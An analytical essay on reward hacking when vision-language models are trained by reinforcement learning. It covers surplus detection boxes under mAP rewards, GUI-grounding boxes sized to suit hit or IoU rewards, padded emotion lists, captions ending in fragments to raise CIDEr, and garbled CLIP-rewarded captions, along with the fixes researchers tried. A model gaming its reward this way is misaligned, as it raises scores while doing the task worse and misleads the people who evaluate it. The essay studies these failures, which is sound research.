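Using mAP as the training reward lowered mAP in evaluation from 14.2 to 11.8. If the policy had simply failed to learn, mAP would have stayed near 14.2, so it had learned something that raised its reward but lowered its test score. Om AI Lab reports the same gap for the run rewarded with average precision at an IoU of 0.5, in which the training score rose quickly while mAP in evaluation stayed poor. The extra boxes did not improve recall, which fell slightly under both unrepaired rewards.

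The reward and the test have the same name and use the same scoring program to compare boxes with human annotations. They differ in how many pictures the program scores at once. Yu and colleagues argue that perception has definite physical answers. This is true of every box in this experiment, but the policy still learned to score well with wrong boxes.

The size of the damage is less certain than its direction. The table appears to show one run per reward. Om AI Lab's post reports a smaller effect from the repair on COCO (from 11.4 to 18.8) and a much larger one on OVDEval (from 12.0 to 30.2).

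### Longer outputs, with and without a KL penalty

Each extra box lengthens the answer, so the hack is visible in Shen and colleagues' plots of answer length during training. Under the unrepaired reward, answers were too long throughout and grew most in the run without a KL penalty. Om AI Lab also found that setting the penalty to zero lengthened the outputs and produced redundant boxes early on. The penalty therefore slowed the listing of extra boxes but did not stop it. Shen and colleagues give no detection scores for the runs that kept the penalty, so it is unclear how much accuracy it would have preserved.

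*Trials, Errors, and Breakthroughs* (2025), a post on the project's earlier trials, gives figures for a run on COCO images with mAP as the reward. The researchers did this run before they tried setting the KL penalty to zero.

| Model | Average length in tokens | Answers of 3,000 tokens or more |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 140 | 281 |
| After SFT | 192 | 238 |
| After reinforcement learning on mAP | 241 | 534 |

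The averages exclude answers of 3,000 tokens or more, so they understate the growth. COCO mAP in that run barely changed, from 23.7 to 23.5, while the number of runaway answers almost doubled. (These mAP figures are on a different scale from the table above, probably because the prompts named fewer absent classes.) Tracking accuracy alone would have missed the increase, but output length is easy to monitor as well.

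### Multiplying by the count

Shen and colleagues repaired the reward with one factor, and called the result odLength:

reward = min(1, true boxes / predicted boxes) × mAP

In the picture of two dogs, the policy that draws two boxes keeps its full reward, 1 × 1 = 1, and the policy that draws eight gets 2/8 × 1 = 0.25. This factor counts every box, including those for absent classes, whereas Pinto and colleagues' penalty of 0.3 applied only to duplicates.

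It also changes when an unsure policy gains from guessing. Boxing the blurred shape still raises the reward from 0.5 to 1 if the shape is a cat, but now lowers it from 1 to 2/3 if it is not. Guessing therefore raises the expected reward only when the chance of a cat is above 40%, whereas before any chance was enough.

With the repaired reward, the answers stayed short even without a KL penalty, and the policy beat both the original model and SFT on both benchmarks. It also began to work out which objects were present before drawing boxes. In one example, it was given a picture of a tennis court and asked to find eight things, including a white swan and an incomplete apple. It first wrote that only the tennis-related items were present, then boxed a player, a person in a hat and a racket. Shen and colleagues call this an "aha moment". The behaviour is less mysterious than the name suggests,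 because the prompt asked for written reasoning and the new reward favours working out what is absent. They illustrate it with selected cases and do not count how often it occurs.

The factor leaves a smaller loophole, because it compares only the number of boxes with the number of true objects. A policy that finds one of the two dogs scores 0.5. If it also draws a box for a cat that isn't there, it still scores 0.5, because it has drawn two boxes for two true objects. In a picture of 20 people where the policy finds eight, it could add 12 boxes for absent objects without lowering its score. Guessing is therefore safest in crowded scenes, where detectors miss the most objects.

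The repair did not guarantee an improvement either. When Shen and colleagues trained on COCO images instead of D³, apparently with the same repaired reward, COCO mAP fell from 14.2 to 12.6. They suspect that COCO's one-word classes are too simple for the policy to learn much from. Om AI Lab suspects that Qwen2.5-VL had already learned what it could from COCO. Both explanations would account for a lack of progress better than for a decline.

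### The price in recall

Penalising extra boxes should make a detector more selective, and Shen and colleagues report that it did. They trained models of three sizes with the repaired reward and found that precision improved more than recall.

| Model size | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 56.1 | 67.3 | 33.8 | 43.8 |
| 7 billion | 54.7 | 74.5 | 33.4 | 41.2 |
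| 32 billion | 57.3 | 74.0 | 47.6 | 48.7 |

The largest model gained almost 17 points of precision but only one point of recall. Recall rose at every model size, but the penalty may have kept it from rising further. Testing this would require training the larger models with a milder penalty and comparing the results.

For the smallest model, even the pattern depends on which figures are used. The text of *VLM-R1* gives its precision after training as 57.57, but the tables give 67.34. The lower number matches Om AI Lab's post, which also gives a lower precision for the untrained model, 50.93. By the post's figures, precision rose by 6.6 points and recall by 10.8, the reverse of what the caution argument predicts. Both sources give the SFT model's precision as 53.15, so SFT improved precision according to the post but reduced it according to the paper. The researchers may have rescored only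 some of the models with a new method. The case for the repair rests mainly on the mAP figures, which agree in both tables.

*Trials, Errors, and Breakthroughs* reports a clearer case of lost recall. The researchers replaced mAP as the reward with a weighted sum of box overlap and a completeness score that counts both missed objects and false alarms. With this reward, mAP was 27.5 on a subset of COCO images with few objects. Adding a reward that favours short answers when they are correct raised mAP to 29.3, precision from 71.3 to 77.0 and recall from 57.7 to 59.1. A further penalty on repeated patterns in the list of boxes raised precision by 0.1 points but cut recall by 1.1, and mAP fell to 28.8. A row of near-identical chairs produces a repetitive list even when every box is correct, so this kind of penalty can lower the reward for a correct answer.

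### What later detectors did about surplus boxes

Most later detection rewards account for the number of predicted boxes from the start. *VideoSeg-R1* (2025), a system that outlines objects in video, first pairs predicted boxes with true ones. Each pair with an IoU above 0.5 earns 1 divided by the number of true boxes or the number of predicted boxes, whichever is larger. Two correct boxes among eight predictions earn 2/8, the same as under odLength. *Artemis* (2025) uses two multipliers. One falls when the number of predicted boxes differs from the true number, and the other falls for every true object that no prediction matches, so the policy loses reward for predicting too few boxes as well as too many.

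Jiang, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction*, needed no separate penalty. Their detector, Rex-Omni, starts from the same Qwen2.5-VL-3B as VLM-R1. For each true box, their reward takes the IoU of the best-fitting predicted box, or zero if that box has the wrong label. If the sum of these values is S, with n true boxes and m predicted ones, recall is S/n, precision is S/m, and the reward is their F1 score:

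reward = 2S / (n + m)

Each extra box raises m and lowers the reward. The table below compares the rewards for the picture of two dogs, assuming every correct box fits exactly. The *VideoSeg-R1* column includes only the box-overlap term of its reward.

| Answer | Plain mAP | odLength | *VideoSeg-R1* | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both dogs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both dogs, six false boxes | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
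| One dog | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| One dog, one false cat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Only the F1 reward penalizes the false cat when a dog is missing. It also raises the threshold for boxing the blurred shape in the corner to a 50% chance that it is a cat.

The formula has a weakness of its own, because one predicted box can count for several true ones. Suppose the two dogs' true boxes overlap with an IoU of 0.6. A single box drawn exactly round one dog gives S = 1.6 and a reward of 2 × 1.6 / 3, or about 1.07, which is more than the reward of 1 for boxing both. The published formula therefore gives a higher reward for leaving out one of any two objects of the same class whose boxes overlap with an IoU above 0.5. *VideoSeg-R1* and *Artemis* avoid this by pairing predicted and true boxes one to one.

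Rex-Omni's results show no sign of widespread under-reporting. Jiang and colleagues first trained it by SFT on 22 million images, then by GRPO on 66,000 examples with a light KL penalty (β = 0.01). On COCO at an IoU of 0.5, the GRPO stage raised precision from 70.1 to 76.3 and recall from 66.4 to 68.1. At the stricter IoU of 0.95, F1 barely changed, from 15.8 to 15.9, so most of the benefit came from reporting the right set of objects rather than from drawing tighter boxes.

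Reinforcement learning created surplus boxes in VLM-R1 but removed them in Rex-Omni. Jiang and colleagues trace the duplicates to SFT. During SFT, the model predicts each box after seeing the correct earlier boxes, and the annotations fix the number of boxes, so it never has to decide when to stop. In use, it continues from its own earlier boxes, and it may repeat one with slightly shifted coordinates or stop too soon. GRPO scores complete answers that the model wrote itself, so these mistakes lower the reward. To check this, Jiang and colleagues deleted duplicate boxes from the models' finished outputs. On VisDrone, a collection of crowded pictures taken from drones, this improved the SFT model's score by 15.3% but the GRPO model's by only 0.1%, because the GRPO model had produced almost no duplicates.

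*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a similar effect in dense scenes. When the policy sampled several answers to the same prompt, those with near-duplicates or large uncovered areas scored below the group's average, and GRPO made them less likely. The paper stresses that no explicit rule forbade either fault. However, its reward includes a term for the number of objects, which plain mAP lacks, and the evidence for the mechanism is a small set of example prompts.

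VLM-R1 failed when asked to find objects that were absent from the image. This case is routine in factory inspection, where most products have no defect. *VD-DeepStack* (2026) trains a model to find defects, and one part of its reward requires at least one box when the product is defective and no boxes when it is normal. Another part counts missed and false boxes. A policy that boxes every suspicious scratch therefore loses reward on each normal product, which the COCO code would have left out of the average.

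### Listing emotions

Including precision in the reward does not stop a model from padding its answers if the scoring merges surplus items before counting them. *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to watch a video clip and name the speaker's emotions without a fixed list of labels. The model began to answer with long lists of overlapping emotion words.

The reward compares the model's words with human labels. Since "joyful" is a fair answer when the label is "happy", the scoring first converts related forms to one word, then merges synonyms. It then replaces each word with its broad group on an emotion wheel, a chart that sorts specific emotions under broader ones. Finally, it computes F1 on the resulting sets of groups and averages the score over five wheels.

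Suppose the labels are "happy" and "surprised". The answer "happy" has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. The answer "happy, joyful, cheerful, delighted" also scores 0.67, because all four words belong to the same group. Adding a wrong guess from a clearly different group lowers the score, so "happy, sad" gets only 0.5. Adding near-synonyms doesn't lower it, and because the wheels group words differently, one of them may match a labelled group that the first word missed. Lian and colleagues likewise explain that synonyms do not affect the score, while more words may improve the chance of a match.

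The researchers tried three length penalties, each multiplying the reward when the model gives more words (n) than the annotators did (m). They had also removed the KL penalty, which they found was limiting performance.

| Penalty | Factor for m = 3, n = 6 | Test score | Overlong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 | yes |
| log m / log n | 0.61 | 68.05 | no |
| m / n | 0.50 | 67.79 | no |
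| 1 / (n − m + 1) | 0.25 | 67.44 | no |

The factor in odLength is m/n. Lian and colleagues prefer this factor or the logarithmic version because the strictest penalty degraded the reward. The logarithmic version is the mildest in this example, but when there is only one label, log m is zero, so any answer of two or more words earns no reward.

All four versions scored well above AffectGPT, the model they build on, which scored 62.52. The version with no penalty scored highest, although Lian and colleagues considered its answers too long and hard to read. Their test uses the same emotion-wheel metric as the reward, so it ignores the same synonyms, and anyone choosing by score alone would pick the version that lists the most words. VLM-R1's benchmark counted boxes that the reward had ignored, so the hack lowered the model's score by more than two points.

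## Locating items on a screen: boxes sized to suit the scoring rule

VLM-R1 exploited its reward by drawing surplus boxes. A policy limited to one box can still vary the box's size. This matters for models that operate graphical user interfaces (GUIs), which receive a screenshot and an instruction such as "open the settings", draw a box round the right button, and click the centre of the box. In *GUI-G1*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model for this task and found that its boxes shrank under one ground-truth reward and grew under another.

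### Two rewards, two box sizes

The researchers, from Renmin University of China and Huawei, used VLM-R1's training code and the same starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. To compare rewards, they trained it with GRPO on 900 examples from phone, web and desktop screens, with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. They tested two rewards:

hit reward: 1 if the centre of the predicted box is inside the annotated box, otherwise 0

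IoU reward: the IoU of the predicted and annotated boxes

They tracked three quantities on ScreenSpot, a benchmark of screenshots with one annotated target per instruction. Its accuracy metric uses the same rule as the hit reward.

| Reward | Accuracy | IoU | Size of predicted boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | rose | fell later in training | shrank |
| IoU | fell | rose | grew |

*GUI-G1* shows these changes as curves without listing the values, so the directions are clearer than the amounts.

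Zhou and colleagues call both results reward hacking. Whether the first one counts depends on how the box is used. If the agent only clicks the centre, the hit reward made it better at its job, and the shrinking box did no harm. The shrinkage would be a problem for a program that highlights the button for a user or crops it for a closer look. The IoU run is a clearer failure, because the proxy reward rose while the agent became worse at clicking. IoU was computed correctly, but it measures overlap, and a click needs only a well-placed centre.

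### The geometry

For a square target icon of 10 by 10 pixels, the hit reward is 1 whether the predicted box is one pixel or 30 by 30, as long as it is centred on the icon. The reward therefore does not depend on box size, which explains why IoU could fall but not why the boxes shrank. A likely reason is that a box lying wholly inside the target always has its centre inside the target, while a larger box can have its centre outside. Among eight sampled answers, the smaller boxes will then tend to hit more often, and GRPO reinforces whatever the hits have in common.

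IoU is lower for a box that is too small than for one that is too large by the same margin. For a 10 by 10 target, a centred 12 by 12 box scores 100/144 = 0.69 and a centred 8 by 8 box scores 64/100 = 0.64, although every edge is one pixel off in both cases. If the target has side a and every edge is off by e, the larger box scores a²/(a + 2e)² and the smaller one scores (a − 2e)²/a². The first is always greater, because a² exceeds (a + 2e)(a − 2e).

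The exact box still scores 1, so this asymmetry alone would not make a policy prefer boxes that are too large, but uncertainty about position would. Suppose the height is right, but the 10-pixel-wide icon could be two pixels to the left or right of the policy's best guess. A box of the correct width scores 8/12 = 0.67 either way. A box 6 pixels wide scores 0.60, while a box 14 pixels wide covers the icon in both cases and scores 10/14 = 0.71, so the policy maximises its reward by drawing the box too wide.

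An oversized box can make the click miss if it extends to one side, though not if it keeps the same centre. Suppose the policy draws a box 21 pixels wide around a 10-pixel-wide icon and the label to its right. The centre is now just outside the icon, so the click misses, but the IoU is 10/21 = 0.48. A box of the correct size placed four pixels too far to the right hits, but its IoU is only 6/14 = 0.43. The IoU reward is therefore higher for the miss. Errors of this kind could explain the falling accuracy, though Zhou and colleagues do not count them.

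Their explanation is that GRPO's selection of samples is biased towards certain box sizes. They write that the hit reward leads it to pick smaller boxes that capture the core of the target, and the IoU reward leads it to pick larger boxes with more overlap. The geometry supports the direction of both effects, but this explanation attributes too much of the effect to GRPO. The IoU reward already favours larger boxes, so any algorithm that reinforces high-scoring answers would move towards them. GRPO does amplify small differences in reward, because it divides by the standard deviation. If half a group scores 0.69 and the other half 0.64, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half the answers were right and half wrong.

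### A term for box size

Adding the two rewards together did not reliably fix the problem, because one of them could still dominate training. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a third term:

box reward = 4 / (1/c₁ + 1/c₂ + 1/c₃ + 1/c₄)

Each c is 1 minus the error in the position of one edge, measured as a fraction of the screen's width or height. The total reward is the hit reward plus 0.25 times the IoU and 0.125 times the box reward. With all three terms, accuracy and IoU both improved further, and the predicted boxes came closer to the annotated size. Training with the box reward alone did not work because the model failed to answer in the required format. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the box reward was too high for poor answers.

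The formula only weakly penalises errors in the size of small boxes. On a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel screen, a one-pixel box at the centre of the 10-pixel icon gets a box reward of 0.996, against 1 for the exact box. After weighting, this difference lowers the tiny box's total reward by less than 0.001, while the IoU term lowers it by about 0.25. The new term may help mainly by distinguishing near misses from distant ones. A box of the right size gets 0.97 if it is 50 pixels to one side and 0.67 if it is 500 pixels off, whereas the hit and IoU rewards are zero for both.

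The full system, trained on 17,000 examples, reached 90.3% on ScreenSpot and 37.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder set of high-resolution screenshots from professional software. InfiGUI-R1, a model of similar size whose reward combined hits and IoU without the third term, scored 87.5% and 35.7%. The two systems also differed in training data, prompt and algorithm, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the size correction.

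Adding terms to the reward can also make training unstable. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) describes this happening in GRPO with a six-part reward that had 15 adjustable parameters, partly because the terms cancelled each other out. Training became stable when the reward was only the IoU of the final box plus a small bonus for correct format. *GuirlVG* (2025) reports that naive reinforcement learning for finding screen elements did worse than SFT under comparable settings.

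Another design has the policy output a click point and a box separately, so stretching the box no longer moves the click. *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026) rewards the point for landing inside the target and the box for its IoU. *GUI-C²* (2026) does much the same, and uses the box only to guide a later refinement step.

### Long wrong answers

*GUI-G1* also traces a form of verbosity to GRPO's length bias rather than to a reward that favours long answers. Standard GRPO divides each answer's training signal by the answer's length, so a wrong answer of 400 tokens receives a quarter of the penalty per token that one of 100 tokens does. During training, wrong answers grew longer and correct ones shorter. Dividing by a constant instead raised accuracy on ScreenSpot from 82.3% to 83.2%.

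Zhou and colleagues also found that InfiGUI-R1 was less accurate when its reasoning was longer, so they trained their own model to answer without written reasoning. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches directly in *GUI-G²*, and their model scored 93.3% without written reasoning and 88.7% with it.

### Rewarding near misses

Tang and colleagues, from Zhejiang University and Ant Group, objected to the hit reward because it gives a click one pixel outside a button no more reward than a click on the far side of the screen. They replaced it with a Gaussian (bell curve) reward centred on the target. They took the idea from records of phone use, which show that people's taps cluster around the middle of a button.

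point reward = exp(−½ [(dx/σx)² + (dy/σy)²])

Here dx and dy are the distances between the centres of the two boxes, and σx and σy are half the target's width and half its height. A perfect centre earns 1, a centre on the middle of the target's left or right edge earns 0.61, and a centre one width to the side earns 0.14. A second term, the coverage reward, turns each box into a Gaussian and measures how much the two overlap. If the centre is right but the sides are k times the correct length, the coverage reward is 2k/(1 + k²). The total reward is the sum of both terms, with a maximum of 2.

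| Box for a 10 by 10 target | Hit | IoU | Gaussian total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 12 by 12, centred | 1 | 0.69 | 1.98 |
| 8 by 8, centred | 1 | 0.64 | 1.98 |
| 1 by 1, centred | 1 | 0.01 | 1.20 |
| Right size, 4 pixels to the right | 1 | 0.43 | 1.65 |
| Stretched to the right, 21 wide | 0 | 0.48 | 1.38 |

The Gaussian total penalises the tiny box, unlike the hit reward, and ranks the misplaced hit above the stretched miss, unlike IoU. It still ranks some boxes oddly, giving a perfectly aimed one-pixel box less reward than the stretched box that misses.

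The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 100,000 examples with a KL penalty (β = 0.04) and tested it on ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected version of ScreenSpot. As a control, they also trained with random rewards.

| Reward | Accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 |
|---|---|
| Random, 0 or 1 | 84.5 |
| IoU above 0.5 | 85.8 |
| Hit, plus IoU above 0.5 | 86.5 |
| Hit | 87.4 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 87.9 |
| Gaussian, only for centres inside the target | 88.4 |
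| Gaussian, coverage term only | 90.2 |
| Gaussian, point term only | 92.1 |
| Gaussian, both terms | 93.3 |

The random rewards serve as a check, because some language models have improved even when their rewards were meaningless. Here accuracy fell over 3,000 steps, from 90.6% to 87.9% with random fractions and from 88.6% to 84.5% with random zeros and ones. The gains from the Gaussian reward therefore depend on what it measures and don't come from reinforcement learning alone.

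The control also raises doubts about the comparison with simpler rewards. Training with the hit reward gave a score half a point below training with random fractions, and below the 88.8% that Tang and colleagues list for the untrained model. But *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a plain hit reward raised a smaller model from 75.0% to 80.5% on the same benchmark. Tang and colleagues' hit run may have been poorly tuned, in which case the 5.9-point lead overstates the Gaussian reward's advantage. SE-GUI-7B, a rival model trained with a distance-based reward, scored 90.3% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 47.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro, where Tang and colleagues' model scored 47.5%.

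All these accuracies depend only on the centre of the box. They support rewarding near misses, but they don't measure whether the Gaussian reward kept the boxes at the right size.

### Scoring the mask instead of the box

In segmentation, the box is often only an intermediate step. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAM-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions such as which part of an aeroplane is the engine. The policy gives a box and a reference point, and the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general segmentation model, turns them into a mask. An earlier system, Seg-Zero, earned its reward by matching annotated coordinates. Huang and colleagues instead run SAM during training and score the mask:

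| IoU of the mask | Reward |
|---|---|
| Above 0.80 | 4 |
| Above 0.70, up to 0.80 | 3 |
| Above 0.50, up to 0.70 | 2 |
| 0.50 or below | 0 |

Suppose the target is a woman holding a large umbrella. A box may fit her well and still lead SAM to outline the umbrella. A reward based on box coordinates would then be high even though a reward based on the mask would be zero. Huang and colleagues argue that the lack of feedback from the mask made Seg-Zero more prone to reward hacking. They do not measure hacking in either system, and their evidence is indirect, coming from scores on ReasonSeg, a benchmark of questions that require some reasoning. In the table below, gIoU is the average of the IoU scores for each image, and cIoU is the total overlap divided by the total union, which gives large objects more weight.

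| System | gIoU | cIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Seg-Zero | 58.3 | 53.4 |
| SAM-R1 with standard GRPO | 57.8 | 51.2 |
| SAM-R1 with modified GRPO | 60.2 | 54.3 |

The middle row, which apparently uses the same mask reward as the last, scores below Seg-Zero on both measures. SAM-R1 moves ahead only after two changes to GRPO, which loosen the limit on how far a step can raise an answer's probability and give every token equal weight. The systems also used different training data. The figures therefore don't show that scoring the mask is better than scoring coordinates.

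The evidence for the tiers is stronger. With a single threshold, gIoU was 56.5 at 0.5, 56.2 at 0.7 and 58.6 at 0.8, but the 0.8 threshold also had the lowest cIoU of the three, at 50.8. The tiers beat all three on both measures. With a high threshold, all eight answers to a difficult image often get zero reward, whereas lower tiers still give GRPO something to reinforce. However, a mask at 0.51 gets the same reward as one at 0.70 because they are in the same tier, and there is no added reward for improving a mask beyond 0.80.

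Scoring the mask also makes the reward depend on SAM, whose parameters stay fixed during training. A policy could learn to produce imprecise boxes that SAM still turns into good masks, and those boxes would be less useful to any other program. This does not seem to have happened on a large scale. SAM-R1's boxes scored 63.8% on LISA-Grounding, close to the 63.1% of the smaller VLM-R1, which was trained directly on box IoU.

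Huang and colleagues also tried to make the policy produce negative points, which mark what SAM should leave out of the mask. The policy placed them outside the target area, but the researchers concede that it never learned to make them meaningful. A point on an empty patch of sky, for instance, is a correct negative but gives SAM little help.

They also tried removing the KL penalty. Performance swung sharply after about 100 steps, and training then collapsed. Zhou and colleagues had trained without the penalty and reported no such collapse, so how much the penalty helps depends on the rest of the set-up.

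### Rewarding what the click does

The hit reward is closer to an agent's purpose than IoU, but it still assumes that one annotated box contains every correct click. Web pages often have more than one element that does the same thing. In a list of products, the picture and the title may both open the product's page, and clicking a checkbox's label usually ticks the checkbox. If the annotation covers only one of the two elements, the hit reward treats a click on the other as an error.

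Yuan and colleagues measured how often this happens by clicking on hundreds of points per page in two working web applications, a code-hosting site and an online shop, and recording the result of each click. On the code site, 17.7% of the working targets either had correct points outside the box or contained a sizeable area that did nothing. In the shop, the figure was 31.2%. They then ran clicks that the box rule had marked wrong, taken from three strong models. About one in five of these clicks on the code site and one in three in the shop did exactly what the instruction asked.

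To test whether a reward this incomplete teaches bad habits, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on 1,589 items from the code site. One version was rewarded only for clicking inside the annotated box. The other was also rewarded for clicking any element known to have the same effect, and 313 of the items had such an element. They trained each version with three random seeds. The first two columns below count a click as correct if it had the right effect, and the last two if it landed in the annotated box.

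| Reward | Code site, new layouts | Shop | ScreenSpot-v2 | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.4 | 91.0 | 75.0 | 83.7 |
| Annotated box | 85.2 | 89.6 | 80.5 | 86.5 |
| Effect of the click | 85.0 | 89.7 | 80.4 | 86.7 |

The average difference between the two rewards was under a quarter of a point on every test. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the errors in the box reward acted as label noise and averaged out. On 96 test items where several matching elements did the same thing, every trained model always got the right result, but chose the annotated copy only 27% to 29% of the time. The starting model already scored 92% on these items, so the better reward had little left to improve. A harder task, a larger model or longer training could give a different result.

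Unlike the errors of the IoU reward, these errors don't give the policy a pattern to exploit. If a page links to the same profile in five places and the annotator boxed one of them, the policy can't tell from the screenshot which one. It may lose reward by choosing another copy, but it can't learn a rule for doing better. An oversized box, by contrast, has an advantage on every screen where the policy is unsure of the position, so the policy can learn to draw larger boxes. *Right Click, Wrong Box* tests only incomplete annotation, so it gives no reason to think that errors related to box size would also average out.

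Judging a click by its effect also creates loopholes. Yuan and colleagues checked 30 targets on which their method and the box rule disagreed, and found that their method was wrong on two. In one case, the Delete links for three different labels opened the same confirmation window, so the program treated all three as equivalent. A policy trained on that judgement could earn full reward for starting to delete the wrong label.

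The results from the three seeds also show that a single run is not enough to compare the rewards reliably. On ScreenSpot-v2, the effect-based reward had a statistically significant advantage with one seed, and the box reward did with another. Changing only the seed moved accuracy by up to 1.3 points for the box reward and 2.6 points for the effect-based reward. The 1.2-point benefit that Tang and colleagues attribute to their coverage term is within that range, as is the 0.9-point gain from Zhou and colleagues' change to length.

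In evaluation, the box rule can only undercount correct clicks, so its errors do not average out. From an audit of screenshots, Yuan and colleagues estimate that the rule lowers ScreenSpot-v2 scores by 0.2 to 1.8 points, depending on the model. For comparison, the median gap between a new model and its strongest rival of the same size is 1.15 points across 28 recent papers. Correcting for the undercount shrinks UI-Venus-1.5-8B's lead over GTA1-7B from 2.9 points to 1.7.

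## Image captions written to raise a score

A photograph has many good captions, but annotators write only a few of them. The earliest rewards for captions measure similarity to those few. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) used REINFORCE to raise one such score, CIDEr. The baseline was the score of the caption the model would give in normal use, so training made a sampled caption more likely only if it scored higher.

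CIDEr scores a caption by the runs of one to four words it shares with human captions of the same picture, giving less weight to runs that are common across the dataset. It measures the overlap as a cosine similarity, averaged over the human captions and the four run lengths, on a scale that can exceed 100. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed CIDEr to measure how typical a caption is, and warned that people often do not judge the most typical caption to be the best.

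*Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) defines gaming as getting a high score on an automatic metric with a sentence that people judge poor. CIDEr-D, the variant of CIDEr that Rennie and colleagues used as their reward, was designed to make this harder. It limits the credit for repeated words and lowers the score of captions much longer or shorter than the human-written ones.

CIDEr tuning raised the CIDEr score of Pinto and colleagues' fourth model from 120.0 to 134.5. More than half of the tuned model's sampled captions had an expected score above 125, compared with fewer than 5% before tuning. Other metrics also improved, at least when CIDEr was the reward. Rennie and colleagues trained one model separately on each of four metrics, all of which compare a caption's words with those in human captions. The table shows how many points each score gained or lost relative to training by imitation alone,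 which scored 90.9 on CIDEr.

| Reward | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU-4 | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Training on METEOR raised the METEOR score but lowered the other three, a clear case of over-optimisation. Training on CIDEr raised all four scores, so it looked safe.

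### Captions that end in "with a"

The captions looked worse than the table suggests. Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, found that 46.4% of the captions from one CIDEr-tuned model ended in fragments such as "with a" or "on a". The caption "A tall building with a clock tower with a" scored 160.1. The imitation-trained model never ended a caption this way.

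A likely reason is that many human captions contain "with a", so adding it often produces a match, while naming the next object risks a mismatch. Rennie and colleagues link these unfinished captions to leaving the end-of-sentence marker out of the scored words. If the marker counts as a word, a caption that stops after "a" ends in a sequence that almost never appears in human captions, which should lower its score.

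Guo and colleagues trimmed the fragments and scored the captions again. They also trained a version that could choose a word only if it completed a four-word run found at least five times in the training captions. This cut the number of words available at each step from more than 9,000 to an average of 56. Another version used a small language model to rule out unlikely words. The figures below are for models with an attention mechanism, which lets them focus on different parts of the picture as they write.

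| Model | CIDEr | METEOR | Malformed endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 95.1 | 24.8 | 0% |
| Tuned on CIDEr | 105.7 | 25.2 | 43.7% |
| The same captions, trimmed | 100.8 | 24.1 | 0% |
| Tuned, four-word rule | 102.0 | 25.6 | 0% |
| Tuned, language-model rule | 105.9 | 25.4 | 0% |

Trimming removed 4.9 of the 10.6 points that tuning had added, so the fragments accounted for nearly half of the gain. After trimming, METEOR was lower than before reinforcement learning. The last row shows that a policy could reach the same CIDEr score without the fragments, though plain tuning did not produce such a policy.

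Human raters preferred captions produced with the four-word rule to those from the plain tuned model, but only moderately. In 1,000 votes on 200 pictures, the rule won 400, lost 251 and tied 349. Many raters apparently didn't mind a stray "with a" in a caption.

There is less evidence of lost variety. Guo and colleagues found that 59.3% of the plain tuned model's captions did not appear in the training set, compared with 77.8% with the four-word rule. They give no figure for the imitation model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. Rennie and colleagues provide indirect evidence. On a photograph of a boat in an odd place, the average probability their models gave to each word of their top caption rose from about 29% to 82% after tuning. A model that gives such high probability to each word will produce fewer different captions when sampled. The top caption also became much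 better, changing from "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it" to "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building".

### A learned score instead of human captions

A reward based on typical captions does little to encourage a model to mention details that distinguish one picture from another, such as wet tarmac or a blue sign. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022), from UNC Chapel Hill and Adobe, based the reward on CLIP, a network trained on image-text pairs from the web, instead of on human captions. CLIP turns the picture and the caption each into a list of numbers, and the reward is 2.5 times the cosine similarity of the two lists, or zero if the similarity is negative.

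The captions became more detailed but much less readable. One began with a sensible description of rows of parked planes and ended "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". "Motion" and "stance" also appeared at the end of captions for bicycles, elephants and a train, which suggests that they raised the similarity score for almost any picture. CLIP had never learned to distinguish a sentence from a string of relevant words, so the reward did little to discourage ungrammatical captions.

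The researchers added a grammar term to fix this. They damaged human captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words, then trained a small network on top of CLIP's text encoder to distinguish the originals from the damaged copies. They fine-tuned the text encoder at the same time. The new reward was

reward = 2 × CLIP score + g

where g is the estimated probability that the caption is grammatical. In the table, the last column gives how often a separate CLIP model, given the caption, ranked the right picture first.

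| Reward | CLIP score | CIDEr | Right picture first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| CLIP | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIP and grammar | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% |

The garbled captions scored higher than human ones on the retrieval test, where human captions scored 29.5%. The garbled captions did contain more detail, but the test also used a CLIP model, which may share the reward's weaknesses. Adding the grammar term lowered the CLIP score by 0.067, which equals about 0.13 in the reward if the fine-tuned encoder scores captions similarly. A caption that goes from clearly grammatical to clearly garbled loses almost a full point of g, so garbling no longer raises the total reward.

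In the published examples, the repetition and stray endings disappeared. But the grammar term checks only a sentence's form, not its truth or sense, and one repaired caption describes a single zebra as "standing together in the snowy ground".

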